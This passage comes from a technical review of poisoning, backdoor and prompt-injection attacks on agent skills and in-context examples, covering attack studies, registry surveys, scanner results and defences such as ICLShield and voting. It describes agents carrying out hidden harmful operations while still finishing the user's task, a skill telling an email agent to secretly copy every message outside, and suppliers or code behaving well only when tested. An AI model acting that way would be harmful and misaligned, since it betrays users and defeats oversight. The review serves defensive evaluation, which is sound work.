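The 95.71 percent attack success rate in the study's abstract is the highest of six results. The same test on the other program gave 17.86 percent. One difference between the programs is that Trace2Skill loads its skills before every task, while AutoSkill retrieves only those that seem relevant. Code writing was affected least, which matters to readers concerned mainly with coding agents.

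With Trace2Skill, accuracy on PAWS fell to 3.81 percent. That is far worse than guessing, as was accuracy with DICE. Fewer runs did less harm, with an attack success rate on this test of 23.5 percent for five runs and 73.5 percent for ten.

The notes were essential to the attack on the two language tests. When Zhang and colleagues left them out, AutoSkill's accuracy on HANS was 96 percent, slightly higher than with no attack. Leaving out the spread across task categories had the same effect. On the coding test, removing either step changed accuracy by less than four points.

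An attacker needs a privileged position to do this, because they must be able to choose and annotate the successful runs the agent learns from, though they can't alter the runs or the results. A supplier who sells a ready-made collection of successful runs would have that power, but a stranger who contributes a single record would not.

The same study provides some of the missing evidence on MemoryGraft. Zhang and colleagues adapted that attack to their two programs and measured its effect on answers, finding attack success rates from 12.20 to 55.14 percent. These successes were wrong answers to test questions, and neither study shows an agent taking a harmful action because of a record in its memory.

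### Altered teaching images

Some skills teach with pictures, such as a screenshot that shows which setting to change. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tests what happens when someone adds an unauthorised instruction to such a picture. The researchers made 36 altered versions of 28 clean skills and paired them with ordinary tasks to get 108 cases. They ran every case on nine combinations of model and agent software. An attack succeeded only if the agent issued the harmful operation that the picture called for, not if it merely planned or mentioned it.

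Attacks through the pictures succeeded in 43.1 percent of cases overall, compared with 26.7 percent when the researchers wrote the same instruction in the skill's text and left the pictures clean. The picture attacks succeeded more often in all nine combinations. Their success rates ranged from 12.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 81.5 percent for GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, so a newer model was not safer here. The agent software again made a difference, as all three models that ran in both Codex and Claude Code were more vulnerable in Codex.

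The text result also shows that commands in a skill's text can still work on many current agents, even though Qu and colleagues recorded a zero for written commands. A user shouldn't assume that safety training has dealt with them.

The altered images had little effect on their own. The altered skills also contained text that sent the agent to the right part of the image without stating the harmful operation, so a reviewer who read only the text would not see that operation. When the researchers restored the original text but kept the altered images, the success rate for the model Kimi-K3 fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent in Codex and from 17.6 to 1.9 percent in Claude Code.

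Some agents avoided the attack because they failed to notice the instruction. In Claude Code, Kimi-K2.6 noticed it in 53.7 percent of cases and tried to follow it in nearly all of those. The newer Kimi-K3 noticed it in 99.1 percent and tried to follow it in 17.6 percent. Failure to notice the instruction will protect agents less as models get better at reading images.

In 36.5 percent of all cases, the agent carried out the harmful operation and also finished the user's task. These cases make up about 85 percent of the successful attacks, so a user who judges a skill by whether the work gets done would have kept most of the skills used in those attacks.

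These altered pictures carry injected instructions, so the figures do not measure how effective a false worked example would be as an image, such as a screenshot with the wrong box ticked.

### Malicious skills in public registries

Researchers built all the attacks above for testing. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what real attackers publish. They collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026 and used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious. They ran those in isolated containers baited with fake passwords, and two researchers reviewed every skill that misbehaved. The team confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of those collected. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

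The true number is probably higher, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and attackers can delay their code or make it wait for a particular event. The researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and 93.2 percent contained code that the test never triggered. At that rate, about 3,850 of the unconfirmed skills would contain such code, though the researchers did not establish how many were malicious.

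Most of the confirmed skills relied on ordinary malicious code. Of the 157, 110 (70.1 percent) downloaded and ran code from elsewhere without trying to override the agent's instructions. Sixteen (10.2 percent) overrode the instructions without running remote code. One of these told an email agent to copy every message to an outside address and not to mention it. Eight skills did both, and the remaining 23 did neither.

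A single publisher skews those shares. It made 85 of the 157 skills, each impersonating a well-known brand, and at least 83 of the 85 ran remote code. At most 35 of the other 72 skills did, or just under half.

The 10.2 percent also understates how often attackers tried to steer the agent, because it counts only direct overrides. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 flaws in the 157 skills, and 119 of them were subtler attempts to influence the agent's decisions, for example by discouraging it from alerting the user. Of the 632 flaws, 84.2 percent were in the skill's main text file and only 8.5 percent in its scripts, so a reviewer who reads only the scripts will miss most of them.

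ClawHub, another skill registry, has had larger campaigns. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from it, partly by following up public reports. Of these, 607 (86.3 percent) listed a malicious program as a prerequisite. Two accounts published 569 of the 703. About a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency, and most of those came from a single account.

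Only 12 of the 703, or 1.7 percent, targeted the agent's own goals, identity or order of instructions. The rest carried out familiar attacks, such as installing malware or stealing passwords. They were new mainly in how they were delivered, since an agent may treat "install this first" as one more step in its task.

Guo and colleagues searched for known bad skills, so their collection can't show how common such skills are. They cite a count by the security company Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills, or 1.9 percent. That is about twelve times the share in the other two registries. They also cite the security company Antiy, which traced 1,184 malicious uploads to one campaign. The two companies' counts overlap to an unknown degree, so adding them would not give a reliable total.

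As far as anyone has measured, someone who installs skills from an open registry is therefore much more likely to meet plain malware than a cleverly altered example. But neither study has a category for false worked examples, and Liu and colleagues' methods would seldom find one. They monitored their containers for stolen passwords, unexpected connections, hidden code and attempts to gain extra privileges. A skill that taught an agent to skip a safety check would have triggered none of those alarms, and the researchers would have counted it as harmless.

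## Testing and screening a supply before relying on it

A skill that teaches an agent to skip a safety check changes what the agent does, and a user can measure that change before relying on the skill. To do this, the user needs trusted cases, which are inputs that the supplier has never seen and whose right answers the user knows. For code screening, these could be a few hundred functions from the team's past reviews, each with the reviewers' verdict.

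### Recording what the model receives

Before comparing scores, the user saves the exact prompt for each case, with the supplied examples in their original order, along with the model's version, settings and answer. Sending a few queries several times shows whether the supplier returns the same examples each time. If it doesn't, one run per case tests only one of the prompts that real users might get.

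For an agent, the record should also show whether it opened the supplied package, because an unopened package will look harmless whatever it contains. In *SkillsBench*, a test of how much skills help agents, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes never discovered the skill packages prepared for them.

### Three conditions on the same cases

The user runs every test case with no examples, with a few of the user's own, and with the supplier's, keeping everything else the same. Comparing the runs with and without examples shows whether examples help at all. Comparing the supplier's examples with the user's own shows whether the supplier adds anything the user couldn't produce in an afternoon.

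SkillsBench is a good model for testing a supply. It has 87 tasks, each of which starts in a fresh container, and a fixed program checks the result. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills curated by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points, so a supplier's published average is a poor guide to what one user will get.

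On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills before starting work. Those agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below agents with no skills, so "a few of your own" should mean examples that a person wrote or checked. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the same benchmark, but its method of repeatedly revising a skill reached 60.7 percent, against 56.4 percent for human-curated skills, so some teams may be able to do without a supplier.

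The run without examples matters because strong models often gain little from them. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's text classification scores by 1 to 3 percent. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10 percent, but lost 4.27 percent on one task. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that three examples made models notably worse at mathematical and scientific reasoning, though most got better at answering questions and summarising. The proposed explanation is that the examples showed only answers, which discouraged the models from working through the problem. The user's own examples should therefore have the same form as the supplier's, or the comparison won't separate the effects of content and format.

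The trusted test cases must also be absent from the supplier's store. If similarity retrieval returns a test case with its stored answer, the model can just copy the answer. Searching the saved prompts for near copies of the test cases will catch this. A hosted supplier can also keep the test queries it receives, so the user should hold back some cases for later tests.

A test needs more cases than many people expect. *Learning by Doing* (2026) compared agents with and without skills on 97 banking tasks, running each task four times. Even with 388 runs per condition, only four of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Because the user's test runs the same cases under all three conditions, the user can also count the answers that change between conditions. If 15 answers change and 12 of them get worse, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about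 3.5 percent of the time.

### Errors by class

Overall accuracy can improve while the most expensive kind of error gets worse. Suppose a team tests 1,000 functions, of which 100 are defective.

| Examples | Defective called sound | Sound called defective | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 10 | 90 | 90.0% |
| The supplier's | 40 | 45 | 91.5% |

The supplier's examples produce higher accuracy but let through four times as many defects. A team should decide how many missed defects it will accept before it sees the results, and reject any supplier that exceeds that limit.

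Averages over tasks can also hide harm. A 2026 survey of agent skills, also titled *SoK*, describes an earlier release of SkillsBench in which curated skills raised the average by 16.2 points but made 16 of 84 tasks worse, by as much as 39.3 points. The survey attributes such losses to skills that gave conflicting guidance on tasks the model already did well. The user should list every case the model got right without the supplier's examples and wrong with them, then read the saved prompts for those cases.

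A user testing an agent has to compare its actions as well as its answers. In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran agents on ordinary tasks with malicious skills installed. They used fake credentials and simulated network connections, and looked for harm in the logs of files, commands and traffic. Agents often finished the user's task and also carried out the harmful step. The test should use the same agent software as the real work, because the software can affect the result. Of 91 attacks, 43 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini with a bare set of tools and 64 succeeded when it ran in OpenAI's Codex.

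The user repeats the test after every update to the supply, the model or the agent software. *SkillJuror* (2026) compares variants of one skill while holding the task, the available helpers and the required output fixed. This design also suits updates, where the user runs the old and new versions side by side on the same model. Users of a store that changes without new releases need to retest on a schedule.

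### The chance of missing a trigger

A supplier can pass all of this with a backdoor in place. If a trigger occurs in a fraction f of the user's cases, one random case misses it with probability 1 − f, and n independent cases all miss it with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1 percent of cases contain an attack, the chance that a test includes none of them is about 37 percent with 1,000 cases and 5 percent with 3,000. If the attack succeeds only half the time, the chance that 3,000 cases include no successful attack rises to 22 percent.

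Even a test that includes the trigger may not reveal it. About three in 3,000 cases would contain it, and if the model gets a tenth of ordinary cases wrong, those three errors are hidden among some 300 others. The list of answers that changed from right to wrong is therefore more useful than the score.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases come from real use. A public test set won't contain a company's internal function names, so if the trigger is one of those names, f is zero and testing more cases won't reveal it. Choosing where to sample can help more than adding cases. If the trigger occurs in 0.1 percent of a company's functions but 5 percent of its payment functions, a random sample of 60 payment functions is about as likely to include it as a random sample of 3,000 functions from the whole code base.

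Another test is to copy real queries, replace the company's names with neutral ones, and see whether the answers change. A changed answer doesn't prove that a trigger exists, since earlier experiments showed that renaming alone can change a model's output. The user should therefore check whether more answers change with the supplier's examples than with the user's own.

An attack may also stay inactive because the agent takes a route that doesn't trigger it. GPT-5.3 Codex, running in Codex, never reached the malicious step in 22 of the 91 AgentTrap tasks built to contain one, so a single run would have made those skills look safe.

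The operator of a hosted service can also see which account is asking, when and how often. It could send sound examples to a new customer, or to any account that submits hundreds of queries in an hour, and altered ones to everyone else. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that malicious code can do something similar by checking whether it is running in a test environment. A user can make it harder for the operator to single out test cases by sending them through the ordinary account, mixed in with real queries over several weeks. Where the supplier allows it, the user can remove the problem altogether by downloading the examples, testing them and then using that same copy.

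### Ways to inspect the content

Since tests can miss a rare trigger, the user should also read the supplied examples, which one person can do for a set of thirty. The reviewer should write down an answer to each input before looking at the stored answer, because a plausible wrong answer is easy to accept once seen. Running a code example is a better check than reading it.

Reviewers disagree about larger packages. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026), two people with security experience independently read 359 skills that software had flagged and disagreed on 121 of them, about a third. The two reviewers who checked 300 of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench for Guo and colleagues agreed on every one. Their job was easier because they were confirming existing labels, but they also had logs of what each skill had done in a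 sandbox. Giving reviewers such logs is probably worth the effort.

Software can check a large labelled store for labels that don't fit. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tested such an audit on images used to train a classifier. The audit compares each item's label with the labels of the most similar items and rates the item as more suspicious when fewer of them match. It stopped an attack that relabelled trucks as deer, because any truck labelled as a deer stood out. For three other pairs of classes, some relabelled images had neighbours that matched the false label, and about a quarter of the attack survived. The figures don't apply to prompts, but the weakness probably does. Bodner's most harmful wrong labels came from the options closest to the true one, where a false label is likely to match its neighbours.

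Reviewers with limited time can start with the examples that are retrieved most often, although Bodner's comparison of this approach with a random 10 percent audit was inconclusive. This order can miss an example planted for a rare trigger, because that example will seldom be retrieved and will rank near the bottom of the list. They should also review the examples retrieved for the most sensitive queries, however rare those queries are.

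Text-anomaly filters look for unusual wording or data. ONION and STRIP did little against five DICE examples, and an example with a flipped label contains nothing unusual to find. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combined a statistical filter with searches for dangerous commands, suspicious data flows, odd software imports and code that exceeds a skill's stated purpose. It caught 93 percent of skills with hidden payloads, 42 percent of those with injected instructions and none of the 11 that destroyed files with ordinary commands. When the researchers ran it on 138,133 real skills, most of the highest-scoring skills they inspected were legitimate security tools.

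A language model can judge whether an action suits a skill's purpose. In AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini read the skill files and flagged 80 of 91 malicious packages and 2 of 50 harmless ones. Five other scanners flagged between 0 and 50 of the malicious packages. Zhuang and colleagues wrote both the benchmark and the model's review instructions, which may have improved the model's results.

A long document can distract the reviewing model. Etteib and colleagues therefore used attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a text influences a model's processing. A small model reads the skill, and a larger model judges only the five passages that received the most attention. In a scan of 134,934 public skills, this method found 109 of the 131 that reviewers confirmed as malicious, or 83 percent. The same large model found 62 percent when it read each skill in full. Those percentages leave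 out any malicious skills that both methods missed. In the laboratory test, where the researchers knew which skills were malicious, the attention method caught only 11 of 21.

### How well skill scanners perform

Other scanners gather evidence before a model makes its judgement. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to collect sensitive operations, then a small model infers what the skill is for and whether it needs those operations. Without the purpose step, the share of malicious skills it caught on one benchmark fell from 96.1 to 29.2 percent. MALSKILLS traces data between files, so it can connect a password read in one file with an upload in another.

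The table gives percentages. The SkillsMetric false-alarm rate follows from its published precision and recall.

| Scanner | Source | Test set | Malicious flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Guo and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 98.4 | 23.4 |
| Cisco, with a model | Guo and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 92.7 | 36.6 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Guo and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 86.6 | 15.5 |
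| Snyk Agent Scan | Guo and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 28.7 | 2.1 |
| VirusTotal | Guo and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 21.6 | 0.1 |
| SKILLLITE | Ou and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 86.9 | 5.1 |
| SKILLLITE | Ou and colleagues | 157 real malicious skills, 299 harmless | 73.7 | 4.8 |
| MALSKILLS | Wang and colleagues | 100 real malicious skills, 100 harmless | 92.0 | 5.0 |
| SkillsMetric | Chen and colleagues | 266 constructed malicious skills, 2,000 harmless | 62.4 | 4.8 |

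High detection usually comes with many false alarms. Sentry's scanner missed only 64 of 3,944 malicious skills but flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones. It detected 97.6 percent of prompt injections in the MalSkillBench results, although the study's abstract says the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. Detection rates did drop for other tools, with AI-Infra-Guard catching 99.2 percent of skills with malicious code but 74.8 percent of those with malicious instructions.

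A scanner's score depends on the model it uses. Cisco's scanner flagged 37 percent of MalSkillBench's harmless skills when Guo and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4-mini, and 46 percent when Ou and colleagues ran it with a small open model. The score depends even more on which malicious skills are in the test. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 21.6 percent of all the malicious skills in MalSkillBench, 87.9 percent of the 703 real-world ones, most of which delivered ordinary malware, and none of the 91 in AgentTrap.

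When malicious skills are rare, most alarms are false. Liu and colleagues confirmed one skill in 630 as malicious in two registries. At that share, 10,000 skills would include about 16 malicious ones. At its rates for real skills, SKILLLITE would flag about 12 of those and 480 harmless skills, so only about one alarm in 40 would be genuine. The rates may be better outside a benchmark, because the popular skills chosen for the benchmark may look more suspicious than most. When Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 public skills with MALSKILLS, it flagged only 620, and a manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 7,500. In either case, a user who gets an alarm should read the skill before rejecting it.

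On all three benchmarks that Ou and colleagues used, SKILLLITE did worst on packages without code, which matters to anyone who wants a skill for its worked examples.

### Examples that are merely wrong

None of these benchmarks has a category for skills whose only fault is a false worked example. MalSkillBench's closest category covers skills that insert biased or false content into an agent's output. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8 percent of these and Cisco's model-based scanner caught 32.1 percent, their lowest rates for any behaviour, though Sentry's scanner caught more than 91 percent. But the researchers made nearly all of these skills by planting harmful instructions in the text, and a scanner can detect an instruction to falsify something without identifying which facts are false.

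AgentTrap includes skills that tamper with output or invent data, such as search results and market prices. These skills are also designed to deceive, and the evidence is in their workflows. A scanner would find no such evidence in a sample that reads past the end of a list.

The harmless skills in MalSkillBench are the 4,000 most downloaded on ClawHub that had passed the registry's security screening. That screening checks for malice, so some of these skills may well contain false demonstrations. If a scanner flagged one for that reason, the benchmark would count it as a false alarm. The published scores therefore don't measure how well any scanner finds false demonstrations, and tuning a scanner to score well may train it not to flag them.

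### What a pass establishes

Passing the acceptance test gives an upper limit on how often the supply is likely to fail. If n random cases show no failure of a given kind, the missed-trigger formula gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 cases, the limit is 0.1 percent, so a team that sends 50,000 queries a month could still get up to 50 bad answers a month. If the test included only 100 defective functions and the model caught them all, the model could still be missing up to about 3 percent of defects.

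Those limits apply only to the examples, model and kinds of query tested. They don't cover a trigger that never occurs in the cases the user sampled from, or examples the supplier adds after the test. A clean scan means the scanner recognised no malicious code or instructions, but the examples may still be wrong.

If the user's own examples did as well as the supplier's, the user has no reason to accept the remaining risk. If the supplier's examples did clearly better, the user can start by using them for work where a person would catch a wrong answer before it did damage.

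## Limiting the effect of bad examples while the system runs

A supplier can pass its acceptance test and still deliver bad examples later. A user can limit the harm by adding trusted examples to the prompt, comparing the answers from several prompts, or falling back to the answer the model gives without examples. If the model works as an agent, the user can also restrict what it can do. None of these measures requires the user to know which example is bad.

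### Outweighing an attack with clean examples

Defensive demonstrations are clean examples added to a prompt for protection. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (2023) used them against backdoors in models. In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) used them against backdoors in the prompt itself. Their method leaves the suspect examples in place and adds clean ones from a dataset the user trusts.

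ICLShield rests on a hypothesis about what a model learns from a poisoned prompt. With ICLAttack's film reviews, for example, the model would pick up the task (θ₁, judge the review) and the attack (θ₂, answer "negative" when the trigger sentence appears) side by side. Given demonstrations S, the chance of an answer y to a query x is then a weighted mix:

P(y | S, x) = P(y | x, θ₁) · P(θ₁ | S, x) + P(y | x, θ₂) · P(θ₂ | S, x)

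The weights P(θ₁ | S, x) and P(θ₂ | S, x) measure how strongly the prompt indicates the task and the attack, respectively. They are, loosely, the model's belief in each.

To support the hypothesis, Ren and colleagues replaced the poisoned demonstrations with written instructions that stated the task and the trigger rule. OPT-1.3B, a small open model, gave similar output probabilities either way. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the model represents the task and the attack separately.

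Let R be the ratio of belief in the task to belief in the attack, P(θ₁ | S) / P(θ₂ | S). Assume that the task always leads to the right answer, and that the attack always leads to the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Ren and colleagues then derive an upper bound on the attack's chance of success:

1 / (R + 1)

Bayes' theorem gives the ratio for m poisoned and n clean examples:

R = (prior odds) · aᵐ · bⁿ

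The prior odds are the ratio before the model sees any examples. The factor a is the probability of a poisoned example's label under the task divided by its probability under the attack, so it is below 1. The factor b is defined the same way for a clean example and is normally above 1. A user can't change the prior odds or the poisoned examples, but can add clean examples and choose ones with a high b.

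In a hypothetical case, the prior odds are 10 to 1 for the task, each of two poisoned examples divides the odds by 20, and each clean example doubles them. The poisoned examples alone reduce R to 10/400, or 0.025.

| Clean examples | R | Bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 8 | 6.4 | 14% |

A third poisoned example would cut the last R from 6.4 to 0.32 and raise the bound back to 76 percent. The user would need four or five more clean examples to offset it, so a supplier who can send more examples has the advantage.

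### How ICLShield picks the clean examples

ICLShield picks half of the clean examples by similarity and half by confidence. For similarity, it embeds each candidate and takes those with the highest cosine similarity to the supplied demonstrations. For confidence, it runs the model on each candidate with the supplied demonstrations in the prompt and takes those whose correct label gets the highest probability.

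The factor b gives a reason to choose clean examples by similarity. A clean example is evidence against the attack only if the attack's rule would give a different answer. An ordinary review without the trigger sentence fits both the correct rule and the attack's rule, so its b may be close to 1. A review that resembles the trigger but has a different, correct label is stronger evidence. The user doesn't know the trigger, so ICLShield uses similarity to the whole supplied set instead.

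In practice, confidence did slightly better than similarity. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, the attack success rate was 92.19 percent with no defence, 43.89 percent with similarity alone, 38.50 percent with confidence alone and 35.97 percent with both. Random clean examples also helped, but less. The improvement slowed beyond six clean examples, whereas the formula predicts a steep fall once R passes 1.

Choosing by confidence can take a lot of computation. With 1,000 candidates, it takes 1,000 extra model runs for every new set of supplied examples, and a supplier that uses similarity retrieval may send a new set with each query.

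### What the bound assumes

Several experiments have found that the order of the examples matters, but the formula doesn't account for this because it treats the examples as independent pieces of evidence. The proof also treats the two beliefs as independent, but they compete. If the task and the attack are the only possibilities, one belief must fall as the other rises.

The proof shows that the ratio is at least R on average over queries. This doesn't limit the attack's success on any one query, or even its average success. Suppose the ratio is 0 for half of the queries and 12.8 for the rest. The average is 6.4, as in the table's last row, but the attack would succeed about 54 percent of the time rather than 14 percent. The bound is useful for seeing why clean examples help and how many poisoned ones it takes to cancel them, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

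### Results on open and commercial models

Ren and colleagues tested ICLShield on 11 open models against two existing backdoor attacks, ICLAttack and BadChain. They tested all 11 models against ICLAttack on film reviews. The table gives percentages, and "accuracy" covers only reviews without the trigger.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, ICLShield | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
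| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 92.19 | 35.97 | 78.25 | 77.32 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 33.66 | 18.26 | 77.38 | 72.71 |
| GPT-J-6B | 71.73 | 19.58 | 89.84 | 83.14 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 99.45 | 38.39 | 90.01 | 85.78 |
| OPT-6.7B | 99.78 | 30.36 | 91.27 | 86.33 |
| OPT-13B | 93.18 | 36.41 | 93.52 | 84.46 |
| OPT-30B | 99.67 | 35.20 | 87.97 | 85.61 |
| OPT-66B | 100.00 | 76.35 | 87.64 | 68.59 |
| MPT-7B | 99.45 | 46.53 | 88.08 | 82.54 |
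| Llama-2-7B | 93.26 | 33.11 | 92.63 | 93.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.63 | 17.16 | 94.73 | 94.40 |

The average attack success rate fell from 84.5 to 35.2 percent. The largest model, OPT-66B, did worst. It lost 19 points of accuracy, and the attack still worked on three quarters of the reviews containing the trigger.

The defense lowered accuracy on news-topic texts without the trigger by an average of 12 points across four models. If the trigger appears in one query in a thousand, the user accepts that loss on the other 999 to protect one. That could make sense if the one query decides whether a payment goes out, but it probably doesn't if the task is sorting news.

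BadChain was harder to stop on Llama-3-8B than on the older Llama-2-7B. In arithmetic, the share of responses with the false reasoning step fell from 86.28 to 14.86 percent on Llama-2-7B, but only from 98.33 to 64.29 percent on Llama-3-8B.

ICLShield did far better than the alternatives in the study. Across the main tests, it lowered the ASR by an average of 29.14 points, against 3.47 for the word filter ONION and 3.06 for back-translation, which translates text into another language and back to break up a trigger. Ren and colleagues state that defensive demonstrations, an earlier method, work poorly against backdoors in the prompt, but they don't include them in the comparison.

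The results for commercial models are not very informative. The study used an open model to choose the clean examples for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, whose embeddings and probabilities it could not access. On film reviews, the ASR fell from 6.86 to 3.67 percent on GPT-3.5 and from 7.16 to 3.88 percent on GPT-4o. But the attack barely worked even without the clean examples, and the ASR counts any triggered review that the model wrongly puts in the target class, so some of the counted successes were probably ordinary mistakes.

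### Whether the supplier is still needed

ICLShield requires a pool of trusted, correctly labelled examples. A user who has one could put only those examples in the prompt and stop using the supplier, which would remove the attack altogether. Ren and colleagues do not test that option, so their results don't establish that mixing trusted examples with the supplier's is better.

A team with trusted examples may still need an outside supplier, because its own examples can be good enough to dilute an attack but not to replace the supply. For example, the team may have 50 reviewed functions from its own code, while the supplier has 50,000 that cover libraries the team has only begun to use. Ren and colleagues also point to agent systems and shared prompt templates, where the examples come as part of a product the user wants for other reasons.

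The user can easily check whether the reply holds in a given case by adding a condition to the acceptance test that combines trusted and supplied examples. The user keeps the supplier only if this combination beats the trusted examples alone. The user's software must also add the trusted examples after the supplier's last step. Otherwise, a plugin that assembles the final prompt could leave them out, or place its own examples next to the query, where they may have more effect.

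### Splitting the examples among several prompts

If the user divides the examples among several prompts, sends each with the same query and takes a vote on the answers, one bad example can change at most one vote, because it appears in only one prompt. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this isolate-then-aggregate in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They designed it for passages that software retrieves to answer a question, but the voting works the same way for demonstrations.

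Suppose a user splits 14 labelled snippets among seven prompts, two in each, and the vote on a new function is 5 to 2 for "defective". A corrupted prompt can move one vote from the winner to the other side, which narrows the margin by two. One corrupted prompt could make the vote 4 to 3, which leaves the result unchanged, but two could make it 3 to 4 and reverse it. In general, c corrupted prompts can't change the result if the margin is greater than 2c.

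A user who sees a 5 to 2 vote, and is confident that at most one prompt is corrupted, knows that clean examples would have produced the same winner. With a 4 to 3 vote, one corrupted prompt could have changed the winner, so the user can send the function to a person.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues tested voting on multiple-choice questions with ten retrieved passages, each in its own prompt. Llama-2-7B answered 78 percent correctly, compared with 79 percent when all the passages were in one prompt. For 69 percent of the questions, they proved that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one inserted passage, a guarantee that testing against known attacks can't provide.

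Free text needs another way to count votes, because two correct answers may use different words. One version extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that enough answers share, and asks the model to answer again using only those keywords. Another combines the models' probabilities for each next token. With these methods, 26 to 38 percent of short answers were provably correct. Attacks succeeded less often than that suggests, at most 15 percent of the time, compared with up to 97 percent on short answers without the defence.

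Voting often performs better in practice than its worst-case guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) split training data among 20 models and had them vote on each token. When an attacker altered a tenth of the data, the attack's success rate against one target fell from 35.7 percent on a single model to 1.49 percent with voting.

Splitting the examples into groups takes more time and leaves fewer examples in each prompt. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long in the question-answering tests. The increase was less than tenfold because each prompt was much shorter. A model that needs five examples to do a task well may do it badly with two. Small groups are also more likely to contain only one label, and in Liu's experiments, base models tended to repeat a label when every example had it. The user should therefore balance the labels within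 each group. Larger groups help the model but leave fewer votes, so a single bad example has more influence on the result.

Voting fails when one supplier provides all the examples. A malicious supplier can put false examples in all seven prompts and win the vote 7 to 0, which looks like strong agreement. More generally, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) state in *Through the Stealth Lens* that when most of the context is corrupt, no method can guarantee a correct answer without some outside source of truth. In tests by Xiang and Wu's team, provable accuracy fell to zero once five of the ten passages were malicious.

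The method therefore suits a collection of examples with many independent contributors, such as a public library or a store that several teams fill. The user should group examples by contributor, so that someone who submits 30 false ones still gets only one vote. This helps only if the contributors are different people, because anyone who can open seven accounts can get seven votes.

Choudhary and colleagues propose a filter that works with all the passages in one prompt. It measures how much attention the model's answer gives to each passage and removes those that get an unusually large share. Attackers who designed their passages to evade the filter still succeeded up to 35 percent of the time. The filter also assumes that only a minority of passages are bad. If a supplier's examples all support the same false rule, none of them needs to get an unusually large share of attention.

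### Falling back to the answer without examples

If a model already does a task fairly well without examples, the user can try to stop supplied examples from pushing accuracy far below that zero-shot baseline. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this by stopping the model partway through its computation.

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and software can read a provisional answer from any of them. Wynn and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that, with false demonstrations, accuracy often peaks at a middle layer and then drops as the later layers pick up the false pattern. Their method checks the layers in order and takes the first answer whose probability reaches a threshold λ. If no answer does, the software uses the model's answer without the examples (zero-shot).

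To set λ, the method compares the two ways of answering on a set of calibration cases with known answers:

loss = (error with examples and early exit) − (error without examples)

The loss is positive when the examples do harm and negative when they help. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and a statistical procedure called Learn Then Test looks for a threshold that keeps the average loss below ε with high probability. A tolerance of 0.05, for example, allows the examples to raise the error rate by at most five percentage points over the zero-shot baseline.

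Learn Then Test requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier methods met this requirement by setting negative losses to zero, which hid the benefit of good examples. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the losses, replacing each loss ℓ with (ℓ + 1)/2 and the tolerance ε with (ε + 1)/2. At ε = 0.05, this let the model stop earlier, using 53 percent fewer layers on average than the older approach.

The tests of the method covered eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and question answering with an older model, T5-Large. In the main classification tests, half of the example sets had correct labels and half had wrong ones. The average loss stayed within the chosen tolerance for every task and model.

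However, some users can get much worse results even when the average error stays within tolerance. Suppose that, compared with using no examples, good example sets lower the error rate by 10 points, bad sets raise it by 18, and the two are equally common. The average rise is 4 points, which is within a five-point tolerance despite the 18-point rise for users with bad examples. Wynn and colleagues found such cases in their data and say that the method gives no strong guarantee for particular worst-case prompts. A backdoor with a rare trigger would barely change the average.

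The guarantee also assumes that future examples resemble the calibration ones. That is reasonable when the examples come from a nurse who sometimes mislabels a case, one of the situations Wynn and colleagues consider, but not when they come from a supplier who can send good examples during calibration and bad ones afterwards. The method needs access to the model's layers, which rules out most commercial models.

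A user of a closed model can run a cruder check by asking each question with and without the supplied examples and sending disagreements to a person. This doubles the number of calls and works only if the model answers reasonably well without examples. In the DICE study, StarChat judged only about half of the functions correctly without examples, so those answers would not have helped.

*Critical-CoT* (2026) has a helper model read the demonstrations and look for reasoning steps that the problem doesn't require, such as BadChain's extra multiplication. The helper is then told to ignore the demonstrations and solve the problem from scratch. This could stop a false step from spreading, but the user also loses whatever the examples were meant to teach.

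### Restricting what an agent can do

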